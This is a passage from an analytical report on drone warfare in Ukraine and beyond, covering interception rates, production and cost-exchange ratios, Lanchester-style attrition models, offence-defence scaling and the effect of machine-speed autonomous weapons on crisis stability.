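Gun crews had a similar problem. Mykhailenko cites an officer who said that the time crews had to detect and engage a drone had fallen from about a minute to about six seconds. The Geran-4, one of the new jets, is roughly three times as fast as the old Geran-2, but speed alone would cut a minute only to 20 seconds. A fixed delay could explain the rest. If a crew needs 21 seconds to receive a warning and turn to the right part of the sky, a Geran-2 that is within reach for 81 seconds leaves a minute to engage it, while a Geran-4 that is within reach for 27 seconds leaves six. Cutting ten seconds from the delay would give the crew a sixth more time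 against the Geran-2, but nearly three times as much against the Geran-4. If this explanation is roughly right, faster drones made command speed more valuable.

Russia launched 15 percent fewer drones in July than in June, but the number that got past the defences rose from about 570 to 640 because the share Ukraine intercepted fell to 86.8 percent. But Welsch reports that hits kept falling, so some of the drones that got through must have missed or done no recorded damage.

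The monthly totals give a rough estimate of Ukraine's interception rate against jets alone. Jets rose from 6 percent of launches in June to 31 percent in July. If the interception rate for each type was the same in both months, Ukraine stopped about 91 percent of propeller-driven drones and 78 percent of jets. In August it stopped 52 percent of jets, judging by the 1,460 kills in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026). This looks like a second and steeper fall, although the figures come from different counts.

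By August, Russia was launching nearly twice as many jets, and most of the 800 it launched in four days flew towards Kyiv. Sending so many towards one city could have saturated its defences. But Russia was also using newer models that were faster or had better guidance, so the totals cannot separate the effect of numbers from that of quality. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) reports more than 630 drones over the capital between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as a year earlier.

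Ukraine had plenty of warning about Russia's jet-powered drones. Russia first used them on a large scale in late July 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026), and the Ukrainian Air Force said at the time that some of its systems could not intercept them. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press published a forecast by a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" that Russia would respond to its losses by building more jet-powered drones. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to prepare.

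### The defence recovers

Ukraine's results against jets then improved every month:

| Period | Jets launched | Shot down | Share | Not shot down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | about 2,800 | 1,460 | 52% | about 1,340 |
| September | 2,730 | about 1,500 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 4,070 | 2,688 | 66% | about 1,390 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | 255, or about 1,090 a month |

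The September kills are calculated from a share that President Zelenskyy announced, and the October launches from the General Staff's 66 percent. The figures for the November week come from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) counts 2,062 of 2,809 jets downed, or 73 percent, for the whole of November, but it covers only night-time attacks. The same tally lists 194 missiles shot down by Ukraine out of at least 159, which shows how rough such counts can be.

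Russia offset most of Ukraine's gains by launching more jets. At its late-November pace, Russia was launching about 70 percent more jets per month than in August, so the number that got through fell by less than a fifth. Without Ukraine's gains, about 2,300 a month would have got through instead of 1,090. Jets also made up most of the drones that still got through. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026) reports that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets that week, compared with roughly 70 other drones.

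From August to October Russia launched about 9,600 jets, and some 3,950 got past Ukraine's defences. If Ukraine had already been stopping 77 percent of them, only about 2,200 would have got through. Adapting three months sooner would therefore have stopped around 1,800 more jets, a larger number than Russia launched in all of July.

Part of the improvement came from new interceptors. In September, Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* that the STING S interceptor had brought down jets for the first time. Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News* (2026) reports that Ukraine responded with turbojet interceptors and with helicopters equipped to shoot down drones.

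However, crewed fighters shot down a large share of the jet-powered drones. On 6 December, commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said that Ukraine could now stop at least 80 percent of jets and 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He also credited F-16s with 40 percent of the jets shot down. On those figures, F-16s stop 32 of every 100 jets and all other defences stop 48. If the fighters ran out of missiles and nothing else stopped those 32, Ukraine's share would fall below its August level. Drapatyi acknowledged problems with missile supply, although pilots now use cannon and cheap rockets where they can. Bronk also considers the flying hours that fighters spend on drones unsustainable.

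The claimed 80 percent is plausible as a continuation of the trend, since it is only slightly above the 77 percent of late November. Nightly data from the start of December still showed Ukraine stopping a smaller share of jet drones than of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*).

Ukrainians did not become safer as the interception rate improved. Fenbert cites United Nations figures that put civilian deaths in October 95 percent above those of October 2025. Missiles are one reason. Based on the explosives that got past the defences, Welsch estimates that drones caused only 28 percent of the destruction in July, down from about 40 percent in 2025.

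### Ukraine's attacks on Russia

Ukraine attacks Russia with slower drones than Russia uses, but launches more of them. Ukraine's drones cruise at about 150 km/h and carry around 50 kg of explosives, according to *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In August, Trench Art's *For Every Russian Drone That Strikes Ukraine, Two Ukrainian Drones Strike Russia* (2026) reported that Ukraine was now routinely launching more long-range drones than Russia, but that Russia had a near monopoly on fast ones.

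Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Zelenskyy called that month for an increase from just over 300 drones a day to 1,000. According to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), the Russian defence ministry claimed to have shot down 118 drones a day early in the year and more than 500 a day in November, with a total of over 122,000 for 2026. The ministry claimed more than 1,000 in a single night five times in November, with a record of 1,441.

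The share of drones intercepted can't be calculated from these numbers, because neither side says how many Ukraine launched. Owl Insight considers the Russian figures almost certainly manipulated, since videos keep showing hits that the ministry leaves out. Thomas Withington, an analyst interviewed by the Associated Press, suggested as a rule of thumb that 10 percent get through. By that rule, about 1,760 got through in November, when Russia claimed to have intercepted 15,848. Bronk writes that usually only a handful out of hundreds get through. If that means five out of 300, about 270 got through in November.

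Even at the lower number, the drones could do great damage because oil facilities are large, flammable and hard to protect. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) calculates that nearly half of the attacks it recorded that month hit the oil and gas industry, and that they affected around 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity. "Affected" can mean anything from a small fire to a long shutdown, so the share of output lost was probably much smaller. Still, choosing these targets partly made up for the drones' limited speed and explosive power.

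The attacks also weakened Russian air defences near the front. Russia is too large to defend everywhere, and Bronk describes how it has moved air defences ever deeper into the country to protect possible targets. More Ukrainian drones therefore get through to attack supply routes near the front, especially around Crimea. A long-range drone that Russia shoots down over a distant refinery can still help Ukraine by keeping a missile launcher away from there, a benefit of numbers that interception shares do not capture.

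In November Russia began to copy Ukraine's use of interceptor drones. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026), a Russian propaganda channel claimed that the Upyr-PVO interceptor destroyed four Ukrainian drones in four sorties on 16 November. An operator steered it by hand until impact. Four sorties are too few to show that the interceptor is reliable, since one that worked only half the time would succeed in all four in one out of 16 such sets. The four kills were also a tiny share of the 1,336 that Russia claimed that night.

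The Upyr-PVO reportedly reaches 300 km/h, and its targets were flying at about 200 km/h. Ukraine's interceptors had roughly the same speed advantage over Shaheds in the spring. If Russia can build enough Upyr-PVOs and train the crews, Ukraine may lose many more of its slow drones and have the same reason Russia had to switch to jets.

### Adaptation at the front

Far more drones fight at the front than over the cities. Ukraine claimed to have neutralised more than 50,000 small Russian drones in August and 43,000 in October. The August total probably includes the record 24,000 copters that Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*. That is about one per day for every 1.5 km of front. Many of these drones look for targets and call in attacks by others, so shooting one down can prevent several strikes. The totals do not show what share of Russian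 drones Ukraine stopped, because they come without launch figures.

Radio jamming used to be one of the cheapest defences. A jammer can stop many drones at once and, unlike interceptors, does not run out. Both sides have found two ways around it. One is to fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio. The Ukrainian prime minister said in November that Russia was using "tens of thousands" of these drones. The cable lets a person steer until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and can break or catch on obstacles.

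The other way is AI guidance for the final approach, as on the Molniya. It needs no cable, but it fails if the software loses sight of the target or mistakes something else for it. Long-range drones now have it too. Welsch reports that a Geran-4 can keep tracking its target if it loses contact with its operator during the final approach.

Both methods force the defender to destroy drones physically, usually one at a time. This brings the fighting closer to the one-for-one trade, in which the supply of interceptors limits how many drones a side can stop. Better attacking drones have therefore made the number of interceptors more important.

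Each side also hunts the other's operators. Russia has specialised units for this, the best known of which is Rubicon. Russia also uses heavy glide bombs, which small drones cannot stop. Bronk writes that Su-34 bombers drop hundreds of them a week, some on concealed teams of drone operators, from about 70 km behind the Russian lines, beyond the effective reach of Ukraine's F-16s.

Suppose a force has 100 crews that each use five drones a day. If an enemy destroys 50 drones in storage, the force loses 50 attacks, a tenth of one day's total. If the enemy instead kills ten crews, the force loses 50 attacks every day until new crews arrive, or 1,500 attacks if training them takes a month. The crews survive and fight again like the launchers in the salvo models, so the square law may apply to them even though it does not apply to the one-way drones they fly.

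More autonomy would change this only partly. If one crew could direct five times as many drones, a force would need fewer people near the front, but losing a crew would mean losing five times as many attacks. A fully autonomous force would have no pilots to hunt, so its enemy would probably look for launch sites, stores and communication links instead.

### Comparison with the Middle East

By Israel's count, Iran launched more than 1,000 drones and about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the twelve-day war in June 2025. Almost none of the drones hit anything, while a few dozen of the missiles did. The drones had to fly more than 1,000 km, which gave Israeli and allied aircraft hours to find them. This fits the evidence from Ukraine that slow drones do badly when crossing a deep defence.

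In the 2026 war Iran could also attack the Gulf states, which are much closer. The defenders again shot down most of the drones, but the defense was expensive. Bronk notes that the Gulf states and US forces used very large numbers of Patriot missiles against Iranian ballistic and cruise missiles, and often against one-way drones as well. Ukraine can usually save its Patriots for missiles because it has thousands of cheap interceptors and gun crews spread over a large territory. A small state with its cities on the coast would have less room to spread out these defenses, even if it bought the same equipment.

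Ukraine also needed those Patriot missiles. Its interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in April, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung considers the shortage that followed the Iran conflict a likely cause. Using Patriots against Iranian drones over the Gulf may therefore have left Ukraine less able to stop Russian missiles.

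## Production, cost and the replacement of losses

In a single battle, mass is the number of units each side has when the fighting starts, but in a long war it is mostly the rate at which each side can supply new ones. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in August 2026 that Russia held about 6,200 Geran drones in reserve (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month*). Russian factories could supply about 200 a day, enough to match the reserve in a month. Russia could double its rate of attack to about 400 a day by firing the whole reserve in one winter month, but over a full year the reserve would add less than 9 percent to what the factories supplied.

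### Attrition with replacement

Lanchester's equations need one extra term on each side to include production. If Red builds a units a day and Green builds b, then:

dR/dt = a − gG

dG/dt = b − rR

When Green has a/g units and Red has b/r, each side builds exactly as many as it loses. Measured from that balance point, both forces follow Lanchester's original equations. Solving them shows that Red wins if:

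r(R + a/k)² > g(G + b/k)²

Here R and G are the starting numbers, and k = √(rg) is the geometric mean of the two kill rates. This is the square law with 1/k days of each side's production added to its starting number.

Suppose that the drones on both sides are equally good and that each destroys one opponent every 50 days. Red starts with 600 and builds 20 a day, while Green starts with 1,000 and builds 10 a day:

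| Day | Red | Green |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 654 | 882 |
| 100 | 876 | 637 |
| 125 | 1,113 | 395 |
| 150 | about 1,500 | 0 |

Without production, Green would have won with 800 drones left. With it, Green's 1,000 drones at first destroy 20 Red drones a day, which Red can just replace. Red's 600 destroy 12 a day, two more than Green can replace, and this shortfall grows. The formula adds 50 days of production to each starting force, which raises Red's from 600 to 1,600 and Green's from 1,000 to only 1,500.

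The result depends on how quickly the drones destroy each other. If each destroyed an opponent every five days, the formula would add only five days of production, and Green would win by 1,050 to 700. Better sensors and faster command could therefore make a war between autonomous forces depend more on the drones each side had at the start, unless both kept most of them out of the enemy's reach.

If kill rates are low enough for production to matter more than the starting forces, the square law applies to daily output. A side that produces a third as much as its opponent then needs nine times the quality to compensate. By RAND's figures, a crewed fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic one, so equal spending would give the robotic side more than a threefold advantage in output.

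The model assumes that output is steady, that new units reach the fight immediately and that nobody attacks the factories. Ukraine has struck drone plants deep inside Russia, but Aris reports that the biggest, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, has stayed beyond reach. The equations also do not fit one-way drones aimed at cities, for which production limits the average number of attacks.

### The cost-exchange ratio

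The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker spends on a weapon divided by what the defender spends to stop it. A ratio above one favours the defender. DroneXL (2026) gives a price of $35,000 to $80,000 for a Geran-2, about $10,000 for a Gerbera decoy and around $5.5 million for a Patriot missile. The Ukrainian charity that funds them puts its interceptor drones at under $2,000 each, as Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The table takes $50,000 for the Geran-2 and assumes that the defender uses either one Patriot or three interceptor drones per kill:

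| Attacking drone | Defence | Cost of stopping it | Cost-exchange ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geran-2 | Patriot | $5.5 million | 0.009 |
| Geran-2 | Interceptor drones | $6,000 | 8.3 |
| Gerbera decoy | Patriot | $5.5 million | 0.002 |
| Gerbera decoy | Interceptor drones | $6,000 | 1.7 |

A defender using Patriot missiles against Geran-2 drones spends $110 for every dollar the attacker spends, but could use up to 25 interceptor drones against each Geran-2 before spending more than the attacker. A billion dollars buys about 180 Patriot missiles or 500,000 interceptor drones. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help after using billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days.

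The cost ratio leaves out the damage the drone would have done. A $5.5 million missile is a good purchase if it saves a power station. The ratio also leaves out crews, radars and scarcity. A good ratio does not help if there are no missiles to buy, and Zelenskyy said in August that Ukraine had received two and a half times fewer Patriot interceptors than the year before.

Jet-powered drones have narrowed the defender's cost advantage. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of stopping one at between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. Most of the cheapest interceptors are too slow. In NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), the Ukrainian MP Serhiy Rakhmanin put the price of suitable turbojet systems at $45,000 to $100,000. If a jet Geran costs $150,000, three times as much as a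 Geran-2, and each kill again takes three interceptors, the ratio of the drone's cost to that of the interceptors is between 0.5 and 1.1.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

Zelenskyy said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Davis gives four million a year for 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry says that deliveries to its procurement agency, a narrower measure than production, were almost 3.7 times those of the same period of 2025. That is an increase of almost 270 percent, not the 370 percent in Powers's headline.

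Industry officials said in November that Ukrainian defence output had probably hit a ceiling (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ*). Money may not be the only limit, because €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine for 2026 was still unused in October.

Aris puts Russia's production at an estimated two million drones of all kinds in 2025. Ukranews' *Russia sharply increases drone production* cites Bloomberg figures for 2026, including a plan for 7.3 million FPV drones and a 117 percent rise in drone output in the year to April. Growth at that rate would bring the total to only about 4.3 million, so either the plan is very ambitious or the figures count different things.

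Most estimates of Geran production come from Ukrainian intelligence, which has a stake in the war, as Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) warns. CSIS cites open-source reports of more than 5,500 a month at the Alabuga plant, which is plausible given the 5,131 drones Anokhin counted in December 2025. Ukrainian intelligence put production of jet-powered drones at 3,000 a month in August, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives a later estimate of 2,000. Ukraine's launch counts fit the higher estimate better. Russia launched about 9,600 jet-powered drones from August to October, so at 2,000 a month it would have needed about 3,600 from its reserves.

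Orders and plans are higher still. Ukrainian intelligence reported a Russian order for more than 100,000 drones in 2026 (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026) and a plan to build 11,000 strike drones in August (RBC-Ukraine, *Скільки ударних дронів Росія планує виробити у серпні*, 2026). The August plan probably includes shorter-range types, since Russia launched far fewer Gerans than that.

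China publishes no comparable figure for its military drones. Davis notes that Ukraine, with the world's 57th largest economy, could afford four million drones a year, and asks what would happen if China began mass production. Chinese firms already supply engines for 2,000 to 3,000 long-range Russian jet drones a month, or 24,000 to 36,000 a year, so their production capacity is at least that large.

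The United States makes far fewer. In August 2023, CSIS notes, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. Press reports around the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. The next effort to buy in bulk, the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme, selects suppliers of small attack drones through competitions called Gauntlets.

The Drone Dominance program has ordered many more drones than it has received. In June, dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026) reported that 30,000 drones were "being delivered". The same week, Edwards's *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more. By August, a lack of components was delaying deliveries from the first-round winners (Roblin, *Component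 Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026). In September, the Pentagon said it would buy about 60,000 drones from the second-round winners (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). The two orders together equal just over three days of Ukraine's claimed output.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) describes a larger delivery to US forces in the Middle East. About 24,000 of those systems were defences against drones. Only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, roughly the number of Shaheds Russia launched every six days in October.

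### Dependence on Chinese parts

Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia depends entirely on Chinese turbojets for the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Each engine costs $35,000 to $40,000, so engines for 3,000 drones a month would cost over $100 million a month. Rakhmanin says that Russia has at least two turbojet plants of its own, though they may make engines for other weapons. Chinese suppliers also provide machine tools and radios, and *A war of drones* reports that they provided 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre early in 2026. Labour also comes from abroad, and CSIS cites reports of up to 12,000 North Korean workers and engineers.

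A supplier could therefore have a large effect on a war without fighting in it. In the example of 600 drones against 1,000, Red needs to build 18 a day to tie. If a halt in engine deliveries cut Red's production by a little over 10 percent, Red would lose the war.

Ukraine can make only small quantities of turbojets, and Rakhmanin says China will not give it the access that Russia has. US law restricts Chinese parts in military drones, which probably makes shortages like the one Roblin describes harder to fix.

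### What factories cannot supply

If Ukraine used all 10 million drones in a year, it would fly about 27,000 a day. At five drones per crew per day, that would take about 5,500 crews. With three to six people in each crew, that is between 16,000 and 33,000 people. Doubling drone output would require twice as many people to fly them, unless software let each crew fly more.

Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones, which would score 13 hits even if only one in ten succeeded. But a crew flying five a day would need 26 days to use them all. Autonomy would strengthen his argument by removing much of the crew's work.

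Launch sites limit how many drones can arrive together. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Drone Base Could Launch Over 100 Jet-Powered Drones Daily* describes a base with eight launch platforms. One such base could launch Russia's average daily output of jet-powered drones, but launching a raid of 800 in a single day would require about eight bases.

Interceptors need sensors to direct them. Meduza describes the Ukrainian network as a combination of radars, cameras and microphones that recognise the sound of the old Gerans' piston engines. Jet engines sound different, so Ukraine may have to replace or retrain part of the network as well as the interceptors.

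CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* explains that many Gerans now relay signals for one another, so their data link is robust only when enough of them are in the air. Each drone would therefore be worth less in a group of a few than in a group of a few hundred. Osburg and colleagues add that the Pentagon would have to change its training, organisation and facilities to benefit from large numbers of drones.

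### Whether good drones stay cheap

Mass production can greatly reduce the price of a drone. UNITED24 Media reports that the price of a Geran-2 fell from about $300,000 to $70,000 as Russia simplified its construction and removed parts such as the engine's starter.

Countering the enemy's defences, however, makes drones more expensive. The Geran's satellite-navigation antenna had four elements in 2023 and as many as 16 by 2025, because each extra element lets it resist one more source of jamming. Some warheads grew from 118 pounds to nearly 200. The Geran-4's jet engine costs about as much as the lowest estimates for an entire Geran-2, and the Geran-4 has less than half the Geran-2's range.

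Cost estimates for American robotic fighters have also risen. According to CSIS, a forerunner of the collaborative combat aircraft had a target price of $3 million but was later estimated to cost $25 million to $30 million. In *The Affordable Mass the Air Force Is Looking For*, McNally (2025) argues that most of a fighter's cost comes from speed, range, sensors and stealth, which an aircraft without a pilot still needs. He proposes a simpler vehicle that a larger aircraft launches on a one-way mission, and estimates that the Air Force could buy five to ten of these for the price of one robotic fighter.

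A more expensive drone can still be the better purchase if it is more likely to get through. If Ukraine stops 95 percent of Geran-2s, Russia needs 20 to get one through, at a cost of about $1 million. In August Ukraine stopped 52 percent of jet drones, so Russia needed only about two. Jets were the better purchase that month as long as each cost less than 9.6 times as much as a Geran-2. In late November, when Ukraine stopped 77 percent, the limit fell to 4.6 times. The cheapest drone is usually the best purchase against a weak defence, but a strong defence can make it very expensive per hit.

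### Redesign and output

CSIS argues that advantage now depends less on having the best weapon at the start than on being able to keep changing it. It describes Russian redesign as taking weeks. One Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 had received its satellite receiver only a week earlier. This shows how quickly finished drones reach combat, but larger changes took much longer to reach mass production:

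| Change to the Geran | First seen | In wide use | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio relay between drones | Summer 2025 | Early 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| Mobile-phone modem | November 2023 | June 2025 | 19 months |
| Jet engine | January 2024 | August 2026 | 31 months |

The last row matches UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, which gives the jets' development time as about two and a half years.

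Russia's jet-powered drones provide the best evidence on whether redesign matters more than output. In August about 1,340 of them got past Ukraine's defences. If Ukraine had stopped 91 percent, as it did with propeller-driven drones in July, Russia would have needed about 14,900 drones to get that many through, instead of the 2,800 jets it launched. The redesign therefore got more drones through than a fivefold increase in output would have. But it had achieved little in June, when Russia still had few jets to launch, and it became less effective as Ukraine adapted.

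Redesign can also reduce output temporarily, as it probably did when Russian factories switched to jets. Having two competing factories helps, because one can keep producing while the other experiments. CSIS contrasts this with the United States, which usually relies on one main contractor and requires formal approval for changes. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reports that Western programmes typically take five to ten years, and recommends judging weapons partly by cost per effect and time between changes. His case for the Lancet, his main example of Russian success, relies partly on Russia's own claim of a 77.7 percent hit rate.

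Software updates need no new production line, so they could spread through an autonomous force much faster than new engines. A new airframe would take months, and drones already in storage might become obsolete in the meantime. At the interception rate of December 2025, about 1,900 of 10,000 stored propeller-driven drones would have got past Ukraine's defences. If the rate rose to 95 percent, only 500 would get through.

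## What this implies for stability between states

States respond to each other's forces before they fight, either by building up their own or, in a crisis, by considering whether to attack first. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe this with two Cold War ideas: crisis stability, which is high when neither side feels pressure to strike first, and arms-race stability, which is high when one side's purchases do not push the other into buying more. Each can affect the other. Missiles with several warheads came out of an arms race and made a first strike more tempting, while the fear of a first strike encouraged states to build nuclear submarines.

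### What a small lead is worth

Suppose that 1,100 drones fight 1,000 of equal quality. Under the square law, the larger force wins with √(1,100² − 1,000²), or 458, left. Under the linear law, it wins with only 100 left. The gap between the two laws is widest, in proportion, when the forces are nearly equal:

| Drones facing 1,000 | Survivors, square law | Survivors, linear law |
| --- | --- | --- |
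| 1,010 | 142 | 10 |
| 1,050 | 320 | 50 |
| 1,100 | 458 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 663 | 200 |

Under the square law, the first ten extra drones save about 14 drones each, while the last 100 in the table save about two each. Well-matched rivals therefore gain the most from getting slightly ahead and lose the most from falling slightly behind, which makes arms races between them less stable.

The same arithmetic can give each side in a crisis an incentive to strike first. If two sides have 1,000 drones each and one destroys 50 of the other's on the ground, the attacker can expect to win the battle with 312 drones left under the square law, but only 50 under the linear law. The incentive is even stronger in the salvo models, where seven launchers that fired first destroyed ten without loss.

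Miscounting also becomes more dangerous under the square law. If both sides have 1,000 drones but each believes the other has 900, each expects to win with 436 left, when in fact they would destroy each other. Under the linear law, each would expect to keep only 100, so fighting would look much less attractive.

Leads may also be short-lived. Russian factories supply about 200 Geran drones a day, so a lead of 100 could disappear within a day. A government that was ahead but knew its rival could build faster would have a reason to attack before it lost its lead.

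### When growth favours the attacker

Lanchester's laws describe two forces that wear each other down. Governments also want to know how easily an attacker could get past a defence, and whether this changes as both sides buy more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study this with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success, S, for any investment A by the attacker and D by the defender:

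E[S] = F(A, D)

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of how easy it is to attack. The first is the defender's investment, D, divided by the smallest attacker's investment, A, that achieves a chosen level of success. The second is F(D/R, D), the success an attacker can expect when the defender invests R times as much. They let the balance between offence and defence change as investments grow. Earlier scholars often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of offence could just beat $1 million of defence, $6 million could just beat $2 million.

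Their main example is a ground invasion across a border with N points where the attacker might strike. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it places D/N units at each. At most M units can usefully fit at one point, and the attacker sends M units to as many points as it can. Each defending unit stops B attacking units. The number that break through at a point is the number of attacking units there minus B times the number of defending units, or zero if that is negative. S is the total that break through across all points.

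Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with ten points and a B of 2. If up to 100 units fit at each point, the model gives:

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers that break through | Attackers needed for 100 to break through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 140 |
| 200 | 20 | 120 | 180 |
| 300 | 30 | 120 | 280 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 | 500 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 | No number is enough |

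As both forces grow, the attacker benefits at first, because it can send larger groups through thinly held points. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Eventually the defender has enough units to hold every point against the largest group that fits there, which they call defensive saturation. "Saturation" here means almost the opposite of what it means when a raid saturates a defence. The result depends on M, the limit on how many units fit at one point, because without it the attacker could always concentrate more units in one place.

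They find the same rise and fall in a model of software flaws. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D, the attacker can expect to have A(N − D)/N usable flaws left. With ten flaws, that is 2.5 if each side finds five, and none if each side finds all ten.

### Why drones might differ from missiles

Missile defence probably does not follow this pattern. Suppose A missiles attack a ship that has D interceptors, each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets past them hits with probability Q. If the defender divides its interceptors evenly, the expected number of hits is:

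E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their weapons, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. With one interceptor per missile, a P of 80 percent and a Q of one, 20 of 100 missiles hit, or 200 of 1,000. Defensive saturation would require a virtual wall of interceptors around the ship, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that so many could fly together without interfering with each other.

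They think defending drones might manage it because drones can hover in a chosen area, coordinate their movements closely enough to leave few gaps, and engage several attackers one after another. Still, Garfinkel and Dafoe called the idea "plausible but far from certain", and noted in 2019 that nobody knew how large a part defending swarms would play.

The war in Ukraine has since shown that interceptor drones can play a large part in stopping drone attacks. Ukraine's interception rate also seems at first to fit the predicted pattern, since it fell during 2025 as Russia launched more drones and recovered in the spring of 2026 once Ukraine had many more interceptors.

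However, most of Ukraine's interceptor drones behave more like cheap missiles, because they do not hover or coordinate with each other, and one that destroys itself with its target cannot engage another. The missile formula can explain the recovery if Ukraine's supply of interceptors grew faster than Russia's supply of drones. With a P of 50 percent, raising interceptors per attacker from one to three cuts the share of attackers that get through from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. The recovery is therefore good evidence that a defender can catch up by investing more, but weak evidence that equal growth on both sides will eventually favour defence.

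Better technology can also reopen gaps in a defence. Russia's jet-powered drones cut the width that each interceptor crew could cover to less than a third. In the invasion model, this is like having 30 points to defend instead of ten. With 500 units on each side, 333 attackers would then break through a defence that had previously stopped every attacker, and the defender would need 1,500 units to close the gaps again. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) acknowledge in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that AI's greatest effect may come from a capability nobody has foreseen rather than from growth in numbers.

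Scholars disagree about how much the balance between offence and defence affects the risk of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attacking is easy, states have more reason to fear each other and to attack early. James Fearon has suggested that an advantage for the attacker also makes the outcome of a war less predictable, which might discourage cautious leaders from starting one.

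### Machine speed in a crisis

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) calls a situation stable if war would happen only when at least one side deliberately chose it. He has argued since 2019 that faster combat could undermine this stability. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war quickly may doubt they would have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might therefore plan to launch on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates in advance to launch. People under time pressure also rely more on snap judgements.

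Under Lanchester's equations, if 1,100 drones fight 1,000 and each destroys one opponent a day, the battle lasts about 37 hours. If each destroys one an hour, it lasts about 90 minutes. The larger force wins with the same number of drones left in both cases, but leaders have far less time to stop the faster battle. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's similar point that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat.

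Altmann and Sauer are more concerned about how two autonomous forces might interact. If opposing swarms were close together in a crisis, their software would have to respond to signs of an attack in a split second, perhaps by firing while it still could. Sun glint, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could look like an attack. Neither side could test in advance how the two swarms would interact. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading then, but no authority could suspend a fight between states in the same way.

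Even rare false alarms could become dangerous if enough swarms faced each other for long enough. Suppose there are 20 pairs of opposing swarms, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance per day of a false alarm that starts a fight. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one fight is 45 percent. If people had time to check the alarms and caught nine out of ten, the chance would fall to 6 percent. These rates are invented, but people caught false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, when missiles would have taken ten to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers would have taken hours.

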